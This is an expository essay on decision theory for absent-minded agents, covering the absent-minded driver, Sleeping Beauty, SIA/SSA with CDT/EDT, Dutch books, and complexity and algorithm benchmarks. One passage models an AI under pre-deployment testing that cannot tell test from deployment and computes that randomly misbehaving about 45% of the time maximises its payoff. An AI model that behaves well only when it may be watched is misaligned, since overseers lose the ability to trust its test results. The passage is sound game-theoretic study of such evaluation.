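Halpern and Pass discuss a game in which this happens. It comes from Piccione and Rubinstein and closely resembles Battigalli's gamble. A fair coin sends the game left or right, and the agent sees which. It can stop and take 2, or continue, in which case it forgets what it saw and has to guess which way the game went. If the game went left, a correct guess wins 3 and a wrong one loses 6. If it went right, a correct guess wins 4 and a wrong one loses 2.

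| Policy | Payoff after left | Payoff after right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after left, continue after right, guess "right" | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Continue after left, stop after right, guess "left" | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Stop after both (and toss a coin for any guess) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three policies pass the causal test. An agent that follows the best one stops when it sees that the game has gone left, because if it continued, it would later guess "right" and lose 6. But it can also see that an agent following the policy in the middle row would get 3 at this point instead of 2. Both policies are self-consistent, so it is unclear why an agent in this position should prefer the one that is worse for it.

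The question is whether the average should matter to an agent that has already seen left, so pointing to the higher average does not answer it. A better answer is that an agent that generally chooses policies from inside cannot expect to do well. As Halpern and Pass note, no single strategy looks best both after left and after right. An agent that chose afresh each time would continue after left, intending to guess "left", and continue after right, intending to guess "right". By the time it had to guess, it would have forgotten which guess it had intended. Its better guess would be "left", which averages ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5, less than any of the three policies in the table.

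Such an agent would also give up as much as 1.5 beforehand to avoid learning which way the game went, because without that information it could stop every time and get 2. An updateless agent never has a reason to hide evidence from its later self or to rewrite its own decision procedure. Many supporters of the ex ante view regard this stability as its main attraction.

Defenders of the ex ante view have offered other reasons for it. If every possible outcome is real, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics and some metaphysical theories hold, it seems parochial to care only about the branch one happens to see. Someone who doubts that credences about one's own location make sense can use the ex ante view without them. The view is also simpler, because the agent keeps the same weights on the possible histories throughout. And it still gives an answer when the agent cannot randomise, whereas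 no policy passes the causal test for the driver without a coin.

The appeal to many real branches will persuade only people who already believe in those branches, and simplicity is a weak reason to give up a larger payoff. Stability is a stronger reason, but mainly for wanting, in advance, to be an updateless agent. In this game, such an agent gives up 1 after left so that it can gain 2 after right. Someone who has seen the game go left can accept all of these arguments and still ask why they should count now. Counterfactual mugging raises the same disagreement.

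Halpern and Pass raise a further difficulty even for an agent committed to the ex ante view. If the payoffs after right are changed to match those after left, 3 for a correct guess and −6 for a wrong one, two policies tie for best. Each is worth 2.5 on average, but they prescribe opposite guesses. An agent that remembers the rules of the game but not which policy it chose cannot recover its choice by recalculating. They suggest that a prudent agent might stop both times. With perfect recall the tie would not matter, because any best act would do. A version 1.1 agent avoids the problem only if it breaks ties the same way every time.

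### The cost of finding each kind of policy

Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when runs are short. This holds with a single observation and at most three steps in a run. It also holds without absent-mindedness, when the agent has only two actions on each observation and a run has at most four steps. Approximation is hard too. Under a standard assumption, no method can get within any chosen margin of the best value in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the margin.

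Finding a policy that passes the evidential test is no easier in general. When there is only one observation, the policies that pass are exactly the best ones, so finding one is as hard as finding a best policy. Without absent-mindedness, finding a policy that passes the evidential test is the same task as finding one that passes the causal test.

The complexity class that fits the causal test is CLS, which contains the problems that one can solve by following a smooth function uphill until no small step gives a real improvement. Finding a policy that approximately passes the test is at least as hard as every problem in CLS, even with one observation and no chance events. The proof that this problem is also in CLS, and therefore CLS-complete, needs the lower limit on positive visit frequencies. This limit is 1 for the driver, because he always reaches at least one intersection, and the usual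 versions of Sleeping Beauty also have such a limit.

CLS-hardness concerns very precise answers. Gradient methods can find a policy that passes the causal test to within a margin ε in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of 1/ε (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). Two decimal places of precision may therefore take little computation, but each further place can multiply the work by the same factor, so 50 places may be out of reach.

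Finding a policy that passes the causal test takes less computation only if any such policy is acceptable. Deciding whether some policy that passes has an expected utility above a given target is NP-hard, as expected, since the best policy also passes. On Dai's road, a gradient method that starts at a random p ends at "always exit" one time in four, because it lowers p towards 0 whenever it starts below 1/4. Restarting it a few times would soon find the better policy there, but not on every problem.

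### Tests on 61 problems

Tewolde and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on 61 problems of three types. The largest problem has a decision tree with about 23 million nodes.

In the *simulation problems*, a tester runs an agent in simulation before deciding whether to deploy it, and the agent cannot tell a test from deployment. If it misbehaves in a test, the run ends and it usually gets nothing. One small example has an agent that gets 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. Before each possible test, the tester decides with probability 4/5 to run it, up to a maximum of two. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected utility is

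U(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

The first bracket is the probability that the agent reaches deployment. The agent's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. But always misbehaving, which is worth 2, also passes the causal test. An agent that expects to misbehave at every other instance values misbehaving now at 0.2 × 10 = 2. It values behaving well now at only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, because if this is a test, it will probably fail the next one. So Dai's problem also appears in a natural model of AI testing. The larger problems of this type have several kinds of test scenario and several rounds of deployment.

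In the *detection problems*, the agent searches a network in which suitable candidates tend to be connected to one another. As in the search for blood donors, it forgets having examined the unsuitable ones. One version is a game of Battleship in which the player remembers its hits but forgets its misses, so it may fire at the same empty square again.

The *random problems* have randomly generated trees and payoffs between 0 and 1, with between three and five actions at each decision.

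The researchers gave each method four hours on most problems. They ran the methods that search for a causal equilibrium from 12 random starting policies and reported the median result. The table leaves out three variants that make predictions about the next step. AMSGrad is a gradient method that adjusts its step sizes using running averages of earlier gradients. RM+ is a form of regret matching that resets negative running totals to zero.

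| Method | Found the best value of any method | Converged | Average rank for convergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (commercial solver) | 36.1% | 27.9% | 8.00 |
| Projected gradient method | 44.3% | 72.1% | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 70.5% | 90.2% | 2.70 |

Gurobi, which guarantees a best policy when it finishes, did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a detection problem with 1,800 nodes, Gurobi took 2 minutes and 40 seconds, while regret matching found an equally good policy in 0.03 seconds.

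The advantage of regret matching varied by problem. AMSGrad converged on more problems than any other method, but the researchers tried 27 settings of it for each problem and reported the fastest, while regret matching has no settings to adjust. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a policy worth 15.87, while RM+ took over three hours and found one worth 16.36. On a simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, all the methods except Gurobi found policies worth 8.54. RM+ took 19 seconds and the projected gradient method took 48.

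In the results the researchers highlight, the other methods found a best policy on every problem that Gurobi finished. This is encouraging, but those problems are small. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while RM+ and AMSGrad reached 0.65 and the projected gradient method only 0.55. Nobody knows the best value on the largest problems, so even the method that does best there could still be far below it.

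Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which these methods do badly. In one, the expected utility is 16x²(1 − x)², where x is the probability of answering "yes". An agent faces this problem if, for example, it hears the same question four times and earns 16 for answering yes, yes, no, no. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, which has an expected utility of 1. Unless regret matching starts at exactly that policy, its first step moves it to always answering "yes" or always answering "no". Both policies earn 0, but they pass the causal test because changing a single answer would still earn nothing, so regret matching stays there. A gradient method that starts near x = 1/2 finds the best policy. In another of their examples, the gradient methods get stuck and regret matching succeeds.

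Both kinds of method fail on the function (xᵏ − ε)²/ε, where they can climb in the wrong direction from most starting points. With ε = 0.1 and k = 50, the best policy is x = 1, worth 8.1. But the function falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.955, so about 95% of random starts lead towards x = 0, which is worth 0.1.

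## Which belief rule goes with which decision theory

The theorem about updateless policies applies to causal agents with SIA credences. An agent could also combine CDT with SSA, or follow EDT with either belief rule. The pairing matters because the number of copies can affect a decision both through the agent's credences under SIA and through the results the agent counts under EDT.

### The driver under all four pairings

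In the original absent-minded driver problem, the first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4 and the motel is worth 1. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, and a driver who follows causal decision theory with SIA credences has no reason to depart from it.

Suppose a causal driver uses SSA instead and expects to continue with probability q at each intersection. He reaches the second intersection on a fraction q of his trips, and SSA splits the credence for those trips equally between the two intersections. His credence is therefore q/2 for the second and 1 − q/2 for the first. Exiting has a causal value of 4 × q/2 = 2q, and continuing has a causal value of

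(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) + q/2

The two are equal when 3q² − 13q + 8 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is q = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74. This driver continues too often because he gives too little credence to being at the second intersection, where he ought to exit. His credence is 37%, but in the long run about 43% of the intersections he reaches are second ones.

An evidential driver supposes that whatever p he adopts applies at both intersections. With SIA, his credences also depend on p, and he values p at

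[p(4 − 3p) + p(4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = 2U(p) / (1 + p)

U(p) is highest at p = 2/3, but the denominator also grows with p, so the ratio is highest at a smaller value, p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. With SSA, an evidential driver weights whole trips by their ordinary probabilities, so he values p at U(p) and chooses 2/3.

| Pairing | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff in the bar | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
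| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1.333 | 0 |
| EDT with SSA | 2/3 | 1.333 | 0 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.743 | 1.316 | 0.017 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.528 | 1.275 | 0.058 |

Some writers accept 0.53 as the right answer. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, divide the trip into two time periods and make each equally likely. A driver who exits at the first intersection spends the second period on the road to the disastrous area. When he sees an intersection, he can rule that out, and ordinary conditioning then gives him a credence of 1/(1 + p) in being at the first, as SIA does. They argue that 0.53 is time consistent, and that only a driver who follows it is safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. But he averages 1.275 per trip on the problem's own payoffs, so no single plan both protects him from their bets and earns the highest average payoff.

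### Why Schwarz gets four different answers

Two rows of the table match, but Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, reports that all four pairings lead to different solutions. The results differ largely because his driver chooses the bias of a coin and then acts on the toss, whereas the causal test compares the two acts directly.

The table gives 2/3 for both pairings, but only the evidential halfer strictly prefers the coin that continues with that probability. A causal thirder who expects to use that coin values every coin at 8/5, and so has no reason to choose it over the others. Schwarz adds that states of indecision can also be stable, provided that the expected bias is 2/3.

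The causal halfer's case is stranger, as Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, worked out in an early draft. Let b be the coin's chance of landing on "continue". Overall, a halfer's credence in "continue" matches this chance, but half of that credence belongs to the second intersection. On the supposition that he is at the first, his credence in "continue" drops to

(b/2) / (1 − b/2) = b / (2 − b)

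For a fair coin this is 1/3. The value of a coin is then a curve in b that sags in the middle, rather than a straight line, so the best coin is always one of the two extremes. If the driver expects to continue less than 74% of the time, he should take the coin that always continues, and if he expects to continue more often, he should take the one that always exits. At 74% the extreme coins tie, and both look better to him than the 74% coin. So whichever coin he chooses, he will then prefer a different one. This matches Schwarz's remark in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* that on one interpretation the problem stays unstable even if the driver can randomise.

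In the draft, Schwarz blamed the whole paradox on thirding. He suggested that a causal halfer should not hold fixed the probability he expects to use, because that probability applies at every intersection, including the one where he is now choosing. If it changes with his choice, the halfer gets the planner's formula and answer of 2/3. But Aumann and his co-authors defended the original plan by separating the present act from the others, and Schwarz's suggestion gives up that separation.

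### Why halving suits EDT

The evidential test depends on the claim that, for any one observation, an agent following EDT with SSA ranks its options by their expected utility at the start. Oesterheld derived this claim as a counterpart to Taylor's theorem.

Suppose the agent observes o and considers new action probabilities for that observation, which would change its policy to π′. Let N(h) be the number of times o occurs in a complete history h. SSA gives each of those instances a credence of

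P(h | π′) / [P(o | π′) · N(h)]

where P(o | π′) is the probability that o occurs at least once. To evaluate the change, the agent multiplies each credence by the utility of the history and adds up over all the instances. A history in which o occurs three times contributes three equal terms, each divided by 3. In general N(h) cancels, and the value of the change is

Σ_h P(h | π′) · u(h) / P(o | π′)

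where h ranges over the histories that contain o.

The agent must observe o before it can act on o, so its behaviour on o cannot affect whether it ever observes o. The denominator is therefore the same for every choice. Histories without o also keep the same probabilities whatever the agent does on o. So the agent ranks its options exactly as U(π′) does.

Dai wondered why anyone would divide credence among the instances of a history only to add it up again. He also thought that setting aside the histories in which no instance observes o was unnecessary at best, and at worst stopped instances with different observations from coordinating. He expected the theory to be close to UDT 1.0 if it kept those histories and used realistic beliefs about the other instances.

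Oesterheld agreed that the division was mathematically pointless. He had included it only because people usually take an evidential agent to have self-locating beliefs. He doubted that EDT could coordinate well across observations, since an agent may favour different policies after different observations. He thought consistent preferences over whole policies required the ex ante view.

An evidential agent that uses SIA goes wrong because SIA leaves out the division by N(h), so a history with three matching instances gets three times its proper weight. In the absent-minded driver problem, this produces the factor of 2 in 2U(p)/(1 + p).

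### One decider or nine

LessWrong user Psy-Kosh showed that an agent can make the same mistake when nobody is copied or forgets anything. In a simplified version of the example, ten people who all want to raise money for a charity sit in separate rooms while someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one person at random becomes a "decider", and on tails nine do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider answers "yea" or "nay".

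| Answers | Donation on heads | Donation on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider says "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| Every decider says "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten could agree on an answer beforehand, "yea" would raise ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550 on average and "nay" would raise $700, so they should agree on "nay". But a person is nine times as likely to become a decider on tails, so each decider has a credence of 9/10 in tails. A decider who assumes that all the deciders answer alike then values "yea" at 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, which is more than $700. Every decider therefore says "yea", and the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

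If we treat the ten people as instances of one agent, this is EDT with SIA. It counts the nine deciders on tails twice, first in raising the credence in tails from 1/2 to 9/10, and again when each decider treats the whole $1,000 as the result of their own answer. One way to remove the second count is to credit each decider with an equal share of the donation. "Yea" is then worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140. These values are in the same ratio as $550 and $700. SSA removes the first count instead. At least one person becomes a decider on both heads and tails, so the credence in tails stays at 1/2 and "yea" is worth $550.

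A causal decider with SIA credences treats the others' answers as fixed. If she expects them to say "nay", then "nay" is worth $700 to her, while "yea" is worth only 0.1 × $100 = $10, because on tails it would cause a disagreement. She therefore has no reason to depart from "nay", the best policy, as the theorem requires. But the rule about disagreement makes this a coordination problem. If she expects the others to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70, so she has no reason to depart from the worse policy either.

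### Bets that guarantee a loss

Many philosophers have tried to settle the Sleeping Beauty dispute with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they are certain to lose money. To see which agents would accept such bets, consider again the tickets that pay $1 on tails, and suppose that a bookmaker now sells them at every waking.

| Pairing | Credence, tails to heads | Tickets counted, tails to heads | Combined weight | Highest price she will pay |
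|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 50¢ |
| CDT with SIA | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 67¢ |
| EDT with SSA | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 67¢ |
| EDT with SIA | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 80¢ |

Viewed from Sunday, a Beauty who always buys will buy one ticket if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the right combined weight is 2 : 1 in favor of tails. A bookmaker can profit from a Beauty who uses one of the other weights by adding a single bet on Sunday, when every Beauty treats heads and tails as equally likely.

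Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets it out with simple numbers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each waking, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she takes every bet and the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and loses 10 twice. Either way, she loses 5 overall.

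A causal halfer finds all these bets fair, and would strictly prefer to take them if the bookmaker improved the terms slightly. A causal thirder refuses the waking bet, which she values at ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10, a loss of about 3.3. An evidential halfer also refuses it, as Draper and Pust pointed out in 2008, using an earlier idea of Frank Arntzenius. She knows that if the coin landed tails, she takes the bet on both days or on neither, so she values it at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5.

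Draper and Pust proposed a different book, in which the bookmaker first tells Beauty that it is Monday. An ordinary halfer's credence in heads then rises to 2/3. She will, for example, pay 20 for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and with the same Sunday bet she again loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Following EDT does not prevent this loss because she gets the Monday offer only once. But the book fails against double halfers, whose credence in heads stays at 1/2.

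Rachael Briggs constructed a Dutch book against evidential thirders in 2010, and Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) restates it in a general form. In one instance, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins 17 on heads and loses 14 on tails. At each waking she can take another that loses 19 on heads and wins 6 on tails. An evidential thirder counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she values accepting the waking bet at −⅓ × 19 + ⅔ × 12, a gain of about 1.7. She accepts every bet. On heads she wins 17 and loses 19, and on tails she loses 14 and wins 12, so she loses 2 either way.

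Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books, in Sleeping Beauty and in a range of variants. On this view, whether Beauty should be a halfer or a thirder depends on which decision theory is right. Some halfers accept this dependence. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving partly by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem. If it is, Hitchcock's Dutch book affects only people who use the wrong decision theory.

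### Copies that see different things

Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. In a variant called Technicolor Beauty, the experimenters toss a second coin to choose red or blue paper for Monday and use the other colour on Tuesday. The colour reveals nothing about the original coin, but when Beauty sees red, three equally likely histories remain: heads with red on Monday, tails with red on Monday, and tails with red on Tuesday. SSA therefore gives heads a credence of 1/3, as SIA does.

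An evidential halfer's choice on seeing red is surely also a sign of what she does on seeing blue, so she still counts both tails wakings. Her credence in tails has risen to 2/3, which makes her combined weight 4 : 1 in favor of tails. Briggs's bets against evidential thirders would also work against her.

Some halfers reply that a better version of halving would keep the credence at 1/2 whatever the colour. Conitzer therefore devised a case in which halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree. Beauty always wakes twice. A fair coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black, and a second coin determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, three histories remain possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains two wakings and exactly one white room, so she should give each a credence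 of 1/3.

Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her a bet for 20 that returns 42 if the second coin comes up "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet for 24 that returns 33 if that coin came up "opposite".

| | "Grey" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

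Before the experiment, all agents accept the first bet, which gains 1 on average. In a white room, a causal agent expects the second bet to return ⅔ × 33 = 22, so she will not pay 24 for it. An evidential agent assumes that she would make the same choice in a black room, since the white and black situations are symmetrical. She values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and accepts. But always accepting the second bet loses 3 on average.

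Conitzer traces the error to a biased sample. When the evidential agent is in a white room, she considers what she does in black rooms, but only in histories that also contain a white room. She leaves out the history with a black room followed by a grey one, the only history where accepting in a black room loses money.

Oesterheld's derivation avoids this result by having the agent hold its behaviour on other observations fixed. That restriction is hard to justify in an evidential theory, because the agent has good evidence that it behaves the same way in symmetrical situations. Psy-Kosh's problem has the same difficulty if the deciders keep their separate identities. For a decider named Anna, the observation "I am Anna and I am a decider" can occur only once, and is nine times as likely on tails as on heads. SSA and ordinary conditioning then both give tails 9/10, as SIA does, and if Anna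 takes her answer as a sign of what the other deciders do, she again calculates an expected value of $910. Briggs's second good pairing therefore depends on copies whose observations match exactly, or on an agent that ignores some of its evidence about the others. CDT with SIA does not have this weakness, because it never counts the other instances' acts.

### A defence of the evidential thirder

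DiGiovanni accepts that an evidential agent who uses SIA may take every bet in Briggs's book, but he denies that this is a mistake. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, before she has anything to update on, she sees that the bets together lose money and commits to taking only the first. If she can't commit, she decides on waking, using the beliefs she has then. She believes that tails is twice as likely as heads and that her choice determines what happens at both tails wakings, so the bet she is offered on waking is worth taking. He compares this to refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging without having committed to pay beforehand.

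This defence makes the dispute depend again on the value of the ex ante view. A certain loss looks irrational only if a rational agent's choices at different times must be consistent with each other, or must be best according to an earlier prior. DiGiovanni rejects both requirements. An updateless agent accepts the second by definition, so Briggs's Dutch book gives it a reason against the pairing, though DiGiovanni does not recognise that reason.

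Schwarz defends causal agents on similar grounds in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. He discusses a game in which each agent plays with a partner of the same kind, and causal agents lose $5 while evidential agents gain $5 on average. He argues that matching the partners in this way makes the game a version of Newcomb's problem. A causal agent would gain $15 on average with an evidential partner. With a causal partner, she loses $5 but would expect to lose $15 if she played differently, so the loss does not show that she chose badly.

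DiGiovanni also argues that SSA does not always do better by the ex ante standard. In his example, ten people are in a room with their eyes closed. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in red can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and each person cares only about their own money. Beforehand, the policy of accepting costs each person 25 cents on average, since ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25. Someone in red who uses SSA and reasons that there would be a red jacket either way keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads and values the bet at +$2. With SIA, the credence in heads is 1/11, so the bet is worth −5/11 of a dollar and the person refuses. Selfish people don't count one another's winnings, so SIA causes no double counting here, even under EDT.

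The belief rule that gives an evidential agent the best bets therefore depends on how closely the others' choices match its own and on whether it cares what happens to them. DiGiovanni finds it bizarre that an agent's opinion about a coin should depend on either. He would also find it bizarre for someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is right to adjust her credence in heads to fit that uncertainty.

### Can decisions settle the credence?

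The betting results support SIA only if we already accept CDT. The bets measure the combined weight, which is the product of a credence and a number of acts, so doubling the credence has the same effect as doubling the number of acts. Beauty would buy tickets at up to 67 cents whether she was a causal thirder or an evidential halfer.

Even if we assume CDT, payoffs can be a bad guide to credences. In Conitzer's example, which has no coin toss, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she believes that her choices at the other two wakings match each other. Pressing Right now gains her $100 whether those choices are both Left or both Right, so she always presses Right and ends up with $100 instead of $200.

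This does not contradict the theorem about updateless policies, because always pressing Left is not Beauty's best policy if she can randomise. Pressing Right about 15% of the time earns more, about $221 on average, and passes the causal test. Conitzer's Beauty misses this policy because she assumes that her other choices are the same as her current one.

Conitzer then adds a biased coin. On heads, which has a 99% chance, the game is as before. On tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times either way, so her credence in heads should be 99%, and she should still press Right, which earns $99 on average. If she mistakenly thought that tails had the 99% chance, she would press Left and earn $201 on average, but the higher earnings would not make her credence correct.

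To exclude such cases, Conitzer considers *additive* games, in which Beauty's acts do not affect how often she wakes or what she observes, and each act adds its own amount to the total payoff. He proves that in these games a causal thirder always gets the highest possible ex ante payoff, even if she sees different things at different wakings. A causal halfer sometimes gets less; for example, she refuses the 60-cent ticket, although buying it at every waking would gain her 10 cents on average.

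Conitzer takes this as a point in favour of thirding, but not as a proof. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise her expected payoff by her present beliefs, whether or not this agrees with Sunday's calculation. Conitzer suggests that a cleaner test might use a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and whose reward is chocolate that she eats at once. Her other wakings would then not affect her choice, so we could infer her credence from her bets under either decision theory. But to decide which credence earned more, we would have to count chocolates per waking or per experiment, and halfers and thirders disagree about which count matters.

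The case for SIA as a belief therefore needs other arguments. One is the long-run frequency of wakings, and another is Elga's premise about Monday. DiGiovanni gives a third, which starts from how likely one was to exist at all. If one was twice as likely to exist in a world with twice as many observers, the result is SIA. If one was certain to exist in any suitable world and equally likely to be any observer in it, the result is a form of SSA that counts all observers, including those with different evidence. He leans slightly towards this form of SSA, although it too can lead an evidential agent into a Dutch book.

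## What the result requires of the copies

The proof that every updateless policy passes the causal test requires that the agent can choose any action probabilities, that each instance randomises separately, and that all instances value the outcome in the same way. If any one of these conditions is not met, the best policy can fail the causal test.

### A driver who cannot toss a coin

As Dai pointed out, no plan passes the causal test if the absent-minded driver cannot randomise. Even the better of the driver's two plans, always continuing, fails it.

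| Plan | Payoff | Credence in first intersection | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Always exit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | +4 |

The proof fails here because it relies on small changes in behaviour. If the driver always continues, exiting instead would lose him 1 at the first intersection and gain him 3 at the second. He reaches each intersection once per trip, so the causal calculation adds these to get a gain of 2 per trip. But if he switches to always exiting, he never reaches the second intersection, so he loses 1 and gains nothing. With a coin, he could exit slightly more often and still reach the second intersection almost every time, but without one he has to change his behaviour completely or not at all.

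A different belief rule would not help the driver. When he always continues, he reaches both intersections on every trip, so SIA and SSA both give him a credence of 1/2 in being at the first. Continuing would look at least as good as exiting only if that credence were at least 3/4.

A fair coin is not enough either. If the driver can toss one coin at each intersection, his best plan is to continue on heads and exit on tails, which is worth 1.25. But when he sees tails, continuing has a causal value of 2 and exiting only 4/3, so he would rather ignore the coin. With two tosses at each intersection, his best plan is to continue three times out of four, but exiting then has a causal value about 0.29 higher than continuing. More tosses bring him closer to the ideal probability of 2/3, but no number of fair tosses gives exactly 2/3. With a die, he can continue with probability exactly 2/3 by exiting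 on a one or a two, and he then has no causal reason to depart from his plan.

Agents that are not absent-minded do not need a coin. For them, the causal value measures the effect of a complete switch on one observation as accurately as the effect of a small one, so the best deterministic policy passes the test. The same is true of Beauty and her tickets, although she is absent-minded. An evidential driver with SSA credences does not need a coin either, because he prefers the plan worth 1 to the plan worth 0.

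Cooper and colleagues concede that the version of CDT that tests policies in this way works badly for agents that cannot randomise. They add that it is often plausible to assume an agent has access to a randomising device. This assumption is plausible for a computer program, but the program's copies may all use the same device.

### Copies that share a coin

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from a number called a seed. If two copies of a program start from the same seed and have made the same calls to the random number generator so far, they will make the same random choice.

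Suppose a single coin, which lands on "continue" with probability p, determines what the driver does at both intersections, and he cannot see the result in advance. He then never gets home, because that requires different acts at the two intersections. His expected payoff is p, so he should set p to 1 and always continue.

But he would rather not obey the coin. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips. Obeying the coin is worth p on average at the first intersection. It is worth 1 at the second, since he gets there only if the coin says "continue". With SIA credences, the causal values are

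obeying the coin: (p + p) / (1 + p) = 2p / (1 + p)

exiting regardless: 4p / (1 + p)

Exiting is worth twice as much as continuing for every p above 0. At p = 0 the coin always comes up "exit", and he would rather continue. So no setting of the coin, including the best one, passes the causal test.

The proof could neglect the interaction between two acts because a small change in the policy rarely alters both. With a shared coin, any change alters both acts together, so the interaction is as large as the effect the causal agent measures, however small the change.

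Copies can share a source of chance without this problem if they can see the result and also randomise separately. The result is then part of their observation, and the theorem still applies. The driver's best policy would be to ignore the shared coin and continue with probability 2/3.

Some shared signals even help. Suppose one intersection has a green light and the other a red one, with each order equally likely. The driver can continue on green and exit on red. He gets home if the green light comes first and ends up in the disastrous area if it comes second, so he averages 2, compared with 4/3 for his best plan without the lights. This policy also passes the causal test. On green he must be at the first intersection, since he would have exited there if the light had been red, and continuing will take him home. On red he is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting is worth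 2 and continuing is worth 1. Correlation between instances is therefore harmless if it comes through what they observe, but the theorem fails when the correlation comes from hidden randomness in the acts themselves.

Cooper and colleagues need the same assumption for a more general result, in which parts of the world can depend on the agent's policy without being exact copies of the agent. They assume that the actions at different times are independent random draws once the policies are fixed, and they show that this assumption cannot be relaxed.

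### One ticket at two prices

In Taylor's model, each complete history has a single utility, which every instance tries to maximise. The instances therefore have to agree both on what they like and on how to combine what happens to each of them into that utility.

Suppose that Beauty's ticket, which pays 1 on tails, costs x at each waking. If she adds up her winnings from all her wakings, the policy of always buying is worth

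½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she instead cares about her average winnings per waking, two gains of 1 − x on tails count as one, and the policy is worth

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

so she should buy only below 1/2. The probabilities are the same in both calculations. She pays the thirder's price if she adds and the halfer's price if she averages.

The theorem covers both cases, because either total or average winnings can serve as the utility of a history. A causal Beauty with SIA credences who cares about the average still gives tails a probability of 2/3, but on tails each ticket raises the average by only half of what it earns. She values a ticket at

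⅓(−x) + ⅔ × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − 2x)/3

which is positive below 1/2. A thirder can therefore bet exactly like a halfer because of what she wants.

### Aims in place of probabilities

Stuart Armstrong built a decision theory on this dependence in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). The agent in his theory has no credence about which copy it is. It decides using only the ordinary probability of the coin, its own utility function, and the knowledge that its copies decide as it does. The ticket prices above are his results for different kinds of altruist. One who cares about the copies' total welfare pays up to 2/3, and one who cares about their average welfare pays up to 1/2.

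The averaging altruist's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. If there are Ω other people she cares about, the tickets raise average welfare by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) on tails and lower it by x/(1 + Ω) on heads. She breaks even at

x = 2(1 + Ω) / (4 + 3Ω)

This is 1/2 if there is nobody else, about 0.57 with one other person and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the population grows. Versions of SSA that count a wider class of observers have a similar problem, because the probability of tails depends on who is in the class. Armstrong treats the two problems as counterparts. Someone who cannot say which observers to count may find it easier to say whose welfare she cares about, though that could also be hard.

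To derive these prices, Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit its future selves to a decision if they will remember the commitment and share its preferences. Beauty can do this on Sunday. But in a variant by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine called the incubator creates one person on heads and two on tails, and nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment. Armstrong therefore adds a principle that agents should make the same decision in any two problems with the same choices, probabilities and consequences, whatever happened earlier. To support it, he imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday and that someone offers to sell her those memories back until she has decided. It seems she should not pay, since they would contain nothing relevant to the choice.

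The argument in the incubator case depends heavily on this principle. Someone who thinks that a person created by the machine should reason from the fact of her own existence would reject the principle, because on that view it matters whether anyone was there to plan.

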